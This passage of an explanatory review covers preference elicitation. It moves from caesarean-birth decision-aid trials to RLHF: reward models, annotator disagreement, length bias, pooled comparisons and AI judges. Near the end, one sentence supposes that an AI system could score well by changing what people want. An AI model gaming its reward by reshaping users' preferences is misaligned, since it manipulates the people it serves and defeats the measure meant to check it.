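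HEXI's *Making decisions about birth after caesarean*, a University of Oxford website about patients' experiences, includes the account of a 42-year-old woman who used the decision analysis program. She was probably leaning towards a planned caesarean when she used it, and it recommended one. She liked that it was based on her own worries and had "no agendas". But she says she made her final decision at about 36 weeks, when she developed severe pelvic pain. The pain was one of the deciding factors, and she hadn't known about it when she gave the program her preferences.

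Other women wanted more direction. One 22-year-old told HEXI's interviewers that if a midwife or doctor had said what she should do, she would have done it. In separate interviews for *Decision making about mode of delivery among pregnant women*, all the women wanted to be involved in the decision, but many were uncomfortable being responsible for it. A computed recommendation might appeal to women like these, but they are also the least likely to question a wrong one.

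Many of those women also wanted information specific to their own medical circumstances. HEXI reports the same complaint about the DiAMOND programs, which could not give women their personal risks. This limits what elicitation can achieve, because even perfect utilities will produce poor advice if a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth is well above or below the average used in the decision tree.

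### A larger American trial

Miriam Kuppermann, who had developed the computerised aids for prenatal testing, helped to lead a trial twice as large, called PROCEED. *Effect of a Patient-Centered Decision Support Tool* (Kuppermann, Kaimal and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,485 women in the Boston, Chicago and San Francisco areas who had had one caesarean and had no medical reason to avoid labour. The researchers randomly assigned 742 to use a decision aid on a tablet before the 25th week of pregnancy, and 743 to usual care.

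Unlike DiAMOND, the aid gave each woman a personal estimate of her chance of a vaginal birth. It was in English and Spanish and also helped women to clarify their values, though descriptions of it don't mention a hidden decision tree or a computed recommendation. According to *Impact of health literacy and primary language*, a later analysis of the trial, clinicians counselled the women in both groups as usual. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in then questioned the women by telephone between 34 and 37 weeks of pregnancy.

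| Result | Decision aid | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Tried for a vaginal birth | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| Had a vaginal birth | 31.8% | 31.8% |

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the five measures of decision quality or the six other outcomes for mothers and babies. The analysis included 1,470 women, so the trial could have missed a change of up to about five percentage points in vaginal births, but probably not the seven points that DiAMOND reported.

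PROCEED therefore does not support the idea that decision aids in general lead to more vaginal births after a caesarean. It is weaker evidence about DiAMOND's method, because only DiAMOND calculated a recommendation from the woman's answers, and that may be the crucial feature. However, the DiAMOND result was weak to begin with, and the increase in vaginal births was quite possibly due to chance, since it appeared in one small comparison and not in a larger trial of a related program.

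In the American figures, about 30% of the women who tried for a vaginal birth ended up with a caesarean. That is far below the 59–75% that women in the gamble study said they would accept, yet more than half of the women in PROCEED did not try. Their first labour, or rarer dangers that the gamble left out, may have put some of them off, and those with poor chances of success may have been less likely to try. Doctors' advice could also have influenced them. Evidently, one group of women's answers to a hypothetical question don't predict what another group will do.

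*Effect of Support Tool on Rates of Trial of Labor*, an interview about PROCEED, mentions that the aid might work differently among women with other initial preferences. *Vaginal birth after caesarean section*, a 2016 synthesis of interview studies, proposes grouping women early in pregnancy by their preference (vaginal birth, caesarean or open to either) and by how likely a vaginal birth is to succeed. An aid has most to offer women who are open to either. If they are a minority, a trial that enrols all of these women will find little change overall, even when the aid helps that group.

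### Five trials together

*The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making* (Whybrow, Webster and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of DiAMOND, PROCEED and three other trials of decision aids for birth after a caesarean.

| Trial | Type of decision aid | Difference in decisional conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2005 | Paper booklet | −6.0 |
| DiAMOND, 2007 | Ratings and a recommendation | −4.2 |
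| United States, 2014 | Interactive computer program | −3.4 |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Paper booklet | 0.0 |
| PROCEED, 2020 | Tablet program with personal predictions | −0.3 |

On average, the aids reduced conflict by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.8. The paper booklets gave both the best and the worst results, so the technology seems to matter less than the setting. The two most recent trials found almost no effect. Counselling may have improved since 2005, leaving less for an aid to add, though five trials in four countries are too few to establish a trend.

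Whybrow and colleagues left DiAMOND's information program out of this calculation because it had no method to help women express their values and so, in their view, was not a decision aid. The average therefore excludes the program that reduced conflict most in DiAMOND. Defining decision aids this way makes it harder to find out whether the values exercise is worth including.

The 2014 American trial came closer to testing that, because its comparison group received two evidence-based brochures. *Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates*, a 2018 review, reports that 41% of women who used the interactive program had a vaginal birth, compared with 37% of those who read the brochures. The trial had only 131 women, so this difference is very weak evidence that the program worked better than the brochures.

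Decision aids were more helpful to women with conditions such as epilepsy, multiple sclerosis or depression who were making decisions about pregnancy. In five trials, their decisional conflict fell by an average of 6.6 points more than in the comparison groups. These women had started out more conflicted, so they had more room to improve.

### Evidence from other decisions

Many more trials cover decisions outside maternity care. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) analysed 209 trials in the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on 100-point knowledge tests than those who had usual care. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, in the 21 trials that measured this. Most decision aids combine information with a values exercise, so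 we can't tell from these averages which part helped.

In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) found that explicit values clarification exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by about four percentage points and slightly reduced decisional conflict. Multicriteria decision analysis, in which people say how much each feature matters and a program calculates which option suits them best, was the most successful type for matching choices to values, but it had no clear advantage in reducing decisional conflict.

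This is the best evidence that showing people the implications of their answers is worthwhile. It agrees with DiAMOND on conflict, which the calculated recommendation there didn't reduce any further either. It may also explain why the slider failed in the survey about blood thinners. A pointer that moves towards "start" or "don't start" shows people little more than the answers they just gave, whereas a proper calculation can surprise them. But four percentage points is a small gain, and the result depends on how researchers decide whether a choice fits someone's values.

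### Did the choice fit?

The simplest method is to ask women what they want and check whether they get it. The Australian and New Zealand trials both used such measures, but they suit birth poorly because no woman can be certain of having a vaginal birth. *How the Mode of Delivery Is Influenced by Patient’s Opinions*, published in 2024, reports on 125 women with a previous caesarean. Of the 53 who wanted a caesarean at the end of their prenatal check-up, 51 had one. Of the 72 who wanted a vaginal birth, only 45 had one, and most of the others needed a caesarean during labour. Overall, 77% of the women had the kind of birth they wanted. A program that persuaded every woman to want a caesarean would raise that figure to about 96% without helping any of them understand what she valued.

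Comparing the preference with the birth a woman plans avoids that problem but creates another. Only two of the 125 women changed their preference after the check-up, so nearly all of them would count as consistent even if they had never heard of the alternative. Many researchers therefore also require patients to know the basic facts. For this reason, Venkatesh, Brodney and colleagues (2021) use an "informed, patient-centered decision" as an outcome in *Patient decision aid for trial of labor after cesarean (TOLAC)*. Trials of prenatal testing have used similar definitions. However, a decision aid can then score well just by teaching facts, and the result depends on where researchers set the pass mark.

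Another method is to ask people to rate the outcomes, work out which option their ratings favour, and check whether they chose it. This is closest to the decision-theory definition of a good choice, but it can become circular if the decision aid uses the same ratings. Suppose a program's ratings are pure noise, so its recommendation matches what women already want half the time. If a quarter of the women who disagree follow the recommendation instead, the share whose choice "fits" their ratings rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the trial would count as a success even though the advice was random. Multicriteria decision analysis is particularly prone to this problem because it tells people which choice would match their answers.

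Researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring values in every group before anyone uses an aid, with different questions from those in the aid. But in DiAMOND, 43% of women did not have the same preference at 37 weeks as at 19 weeks. Researchers who measured values only at the start would count a woman who thought carefully and changed her mind as having made the wrong choice.

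## Human comparisons used to train language models

Companies that build language models pay people to judge answers written for somebody else, whereas the women in the DiAMOND trial rated outcomes they might face themselves. An annotator reads a request and two answers, and says which answer is better. This is probably the largest current use of preference elicitation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one public collection in which over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged more than 40,000 pairs of answers. The paper also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for this work, despite having the strongest language models.

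### From comparisons to rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure in the form that became standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and rank its models' answers. The team first trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate the examples. It then used the rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, it trained the language model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. The contractors preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the retrained model was a hundred times smaller.

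Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logit noise model from the stroke example, with the reward of a second answer in place of the cut-off. Suppose annotators choose A over B 75% of the time. The odds are three to one, so the gap in reward is ln 3, or 1.10. If B beats a third answer, C, equally often, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the choices annotators made.

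Training then adjusts the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but keep the formula.

The formula assumes that the chance of someone choosing the lower-reward answer depends only on the gap in reward. It leaves out who is answering, how tired they are and which answer they saw first. It also assumes one set of rewards for everyone. If A is chosen 75% of the time, the fitted gap is the same whether each person chooses A three times in four or three-quarters of people always choose A. The formula also doesn't separate how many people prefer an answer from how strongly they prefer it. If nearly everyone rejects an answer because of a spelling mistake, the gap in reward will be large even if the mistake hardly matters to anyone.

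### How often annotators agree

Low agreement was a problem from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, reported that its comparisons had no clear right answer, especially when the two texts were similar. It also noted that testing a model on the same annotators who trained it shows only that the model fits those annotators.

Recent figures are much higher, but they come from data filtered for agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89. They collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. An earlier collection by the same method, HelpSteer2, scored 0.88. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a kappa of only 0.39 in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations. They inferred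 preferences from separate helpfulness scores, which may explain part of the drop, but kappa was even lower, at 0.27, in a second unfiltered collection, MultiPref.

Agreement also depends on the topic. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as the practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That is probably too low, because both experts' errors reduce their agreement, while a model could avoid adding errors of its own. If the experts shared one view and erred independently, each would be wrong about 17% of the time, and a model that had learned the shared view would match about 83% of individual labels.

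Annotators may not share the same preferences, however. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read a sample of these and attributed over three-quarters of the disagreements to vague requests or differences in taste. Length played a part in about two-fifths of the disagreements, and factual or other errors in 14% to 24%. The annotators did not explain their choices, so the researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and they agreed only moderately on them. A careless choice between responses of unequal length would look much like a difference in taste.

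### Asking the same person again

Few collections of comparisons include repeated judgments by the same person, which would separate carelessness from taste. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small set. Its participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of cases. That implies an error rate of about 20% per judgment, if errors are independent and nobody is indifferent. People repeated their choice more often when they had first called it "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better" (74% against 59%), but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

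In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral judgements are stable by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had already waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a changed order to make the repetition less noticeable. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

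When one patient had a much stronger claim, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. A person asked twice about a controversial pair would therefore give the same answer roughly 80% of the time, which is about as often as people repeat their choices between money gambles. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

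Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it. They were least consistent when, judging by their other answers, they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. An inconsistent choice between near-equals matters little when someone is buying a snack, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney. Close cases also provide the most information about how a person weighs one feature against another, so the answers most useful to a program are the least reliable.

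The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the disagreement within people comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, since models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The comparison between people used models that drew on all their sessions, which makes the six-point gap look smaller. Still, individual differences were large enough to be useful in another kidney study, *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), where models of individuals predicted choices better than models of groups.

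Scores can be less consistent than choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

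Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such errors are biased as well as random. The less consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this bias may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

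### Fatigue, length and wording

There is little direct evidence about fatigue in comparing chatbot answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts. Over successive batches, their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 labels to as many as 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of them had the longest runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a demanding rule for comparing routes in a simple computer game. When people also had to learn a second game, those taught the harder rule had more trouble concentrating, and the training no longer had a detectable effect on their choices.

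The evidence on length is much stronger, though the size of the effect varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest preference for longer answers, while *WorldPM* (2025) identified length as the main stylistic influence on preference data. Longer answers often contain more of what people asked for, so some of this preference may be reasonable, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges. The harm is clearer in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers that won comparisons were longer, but that preference was negatively associated with safety ratings. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a comparison website run by the French government, adds that a faster reply or a more confident tone may also win votes, and that some visitors may not read both answers.

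Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the wording of the question. They asked some people which route they preferred, others which had better immediate outcomes, and others which showed better decision-making. Answers shifted slightly in the intended direction, but with nine people in each group, only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. For chatbots, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that asking only which answer is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to harmful text. This is plausible, since people asked which of two holidays to cancel focus more on the drawbacks than people asked which they would prefer, but it would need testing with annotators.

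### What pooling removes

The programs in earlier sections mostly learned one person's preferences to help that person. Chajewska and colleagues started from other women's utilities, but then questioned the new patient. A language model trained on pooled comparisons can apply the annotators' preferences to a new user without asking that user any questions.

Pooling largely cancels out independent random errors. A single mistaken answer could ruin a recommendation from UTPref, but it hardly affects a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Pooling doesn't reduce other problems in the same way. The table compares three invented cases in which a majority of annotators decides between answers A and B.

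- With random error, everyone would prefer A on reflection, but each annotator picks B by mistake 20% of the time.
- With a shared bias, everyone would again prefer A on reflection, by 0.5 units of reward, but B is longer and its length adds 1 unit to its apparent reward. Each annotator therefore picks B 62% of the time.
- With real disagreement, 60% of people want A, 40% want B, and nobody makes a mistake.

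| Annotators per pair | Random error: chance that B wins | Shared bias: chance that B wins | Real disagreement: people who get the answer they like less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 62% | 48% |
| 3 | 10% | 68% | 47% |
| 9 | 2% | 78% | 45% |
| 101 | Almost 0 | 99% | 40% |

If annotators share a bias, adding more of them makes the biased result more certain. When people genuinely disagree, extra answers identify the majority preference, but in a 60–40 split, 40% of people still get the answer they like less. A reproducible result is therefore not necessarily a good one. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgements about where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. When they split the conversations randomly in half, both halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. But an error shared by all the annotators would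 have appeared in both halves.

Pooling can also favour an answer that is worse for people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) attribute the single reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons to a "mythical user". Suppose 60% of people give answer A a utility of 0.6 and B 0.4, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 1. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by β = 10, the majority choose A 88% of the time and the minority almost never do. A wins 53% of all comparisons and gets the higher reward, although its average utility is only 0.36, against 0.64 for B.

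Noisier answers would help here. With β = 1, B wins 56% of comparisons, because people with a weak preference choose almost at random while those with a strong one still mostly choose B. Comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only through how often people mistakenly choose the option they like less, so they reveal very little when such mistakes are rare.

Gölz and colleagues measure a method's worst-case loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2. The standard method's worst-case ratio is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the language model close to its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, achieves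 β/2. With β = 10, that still allows a fivefold loss, and Nash learning would also choose A in the example because A wins the vote. These worst-case ratios don't measure how much real users lose.

### Modelling the disagreement

One response is to stop fitting a single set of rewards to everyone. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of rewards. It was clearly better than standard models at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed. Standard models often scored one answer in these pairs higher by about as much as if everyone had agreed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes fitting several reward functions, so that the share of them scoring an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. This requires several judgements of the same pair, and most pairs in one of the datasets used had only one.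 The filtering that gave Wang and colleagues their high kappa also removes the pairs that would be most useful for training such a model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that estimate how noisy each annotator is, then choose which comparison to present and whom to ask. Like the earlier programs, these methods use adaptive questioning. They may also share those programs' main difficulty if the most informative comparisons are close ones, like those in the kidney study.

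The answers people are asked to compare limit what any of these methods can learn. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to compare answers written to express different values. The English answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values at once raised this to 60%, and the team used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons. Similarly, varied suggestions in FlatFinder drew out preferences that the best matches did not. However, the survey's answers differed in values by design, so its results may overstate how much values matter in everyday requests.

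Ghafouri and colleagues object that this work treats annotators' answers as preferences. If someone rates the same greeting at 10 and later at 100, fitting a model to that person would only preserve the noise. They would first repeat some questions and reword others, then drop or give less weight to answers that reflect no preference. They concede that checking every answer would be expensive, but think repeating a small set of questions would help.

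Knowing more about a user doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the ordinary one 41.9%. When the instructions told the model to use personal facts wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also replace some of the human comparisons with AI judgements. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements help to train the reward model. Written principles are easier to inspect than thousands of individual choices, and an AI judge is cheap and doesn't get tired. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 examples. Agreement between people and AI judges ranged from about 80% to 90%, and AI judges agreed with each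 other more than 90% of the time.

But AI judges can agree because they share a bias, as in the middle column of the table. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer improved its rank by 1.3 places, and by up to three places in longer conversations. Ai and colleagues tested eight AI judges, and even the steadiest reversed about a quarter of their choices when the two answers swapped places. A much smaller model trained on human comparisons predicted people's choices better than any of the eight. In the memory study, an AI judge with access to the user's personal facts predicted strong preferences only 59.6% of the time, and chose personalised answers much more often than users did. The high agreement in *TaP* may therefore not carry over to tasks where people's tastes differ.

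Principles don't remove the need for judgement either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that annotators have wide discretion in applying terms such as "helpful" and "harmless", and use that discretion differently. A principle that favours helpful answers doesn't specify how long they should be.

### Language models that ask questions

A language model can also question the user directly, which is closer to the original idea of preference elicitation. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had models interview people about which articles they would like to read, what makes an email address valid and when an action is morally acceptable. The interviews often led to more accurate predictions of people's decisions than instructions people wrote or examples they labelled. The interviews also took similar or less mental effort, and raised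 considerations people had not thought of.

An interviewer that asks whatever seems natural doesn't measure how informative each question is. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) does this by keeping a probability distribution over the user's preferences and choosing informative questions, which the language model then puts into words. The more recent *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* also adapts its questions to the user's answers. These methods avoid pooling, and open questions let people mention things that no pair of answers would reveal. But people's self-descriptions can be incomplete, as with the proxies for course allocation, and a consideration that the interviewer raises may change the preference it is trying to measure.

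### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes and rejects the dominant view, which is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. The view appeals mainly because it lets people decide for themselves what is good for them, and a developer who overrides them needs some other authority for doing so. It can also accommodate much of the evidence on error, because a careless click is not a preference and supporters can aim at what people would want if they were informed and had time to think. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a leading supporter, acknowledges that preferences change, conflict and can be antisocial, but treats these as problems to solve within the approach.

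Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think there is a more basic problem. People have reasons for their preferences, but a comparison records only which response they preferred. Someone may value both honesty and kindness without having a fixed way to weigh one against the other, in which case no single number represents what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold AI systems to standards suited to their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

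*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A system could then score well by changing what people want, and a measure of preference satisfaction would not distinguish this from serving people well. Film recommendations raised a milder version of the problem, since they influence what people watch and how they rate it.

Agreeing on standards would still require asking people what they want, with the problems of wording and disagreement described above. But people can discuss a proposed standard and revise it in response to objections, which annotators choosing between thousands of pairs cannot do. The clinical comparisons support using a standard where the stakes are high, because a medical assistant should be safe whether or not people prefer its answers. For length, tone and format, only the reader's preferences seem to matter,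 and pooled comparisons are a poor guide to those because tastes differ so much.
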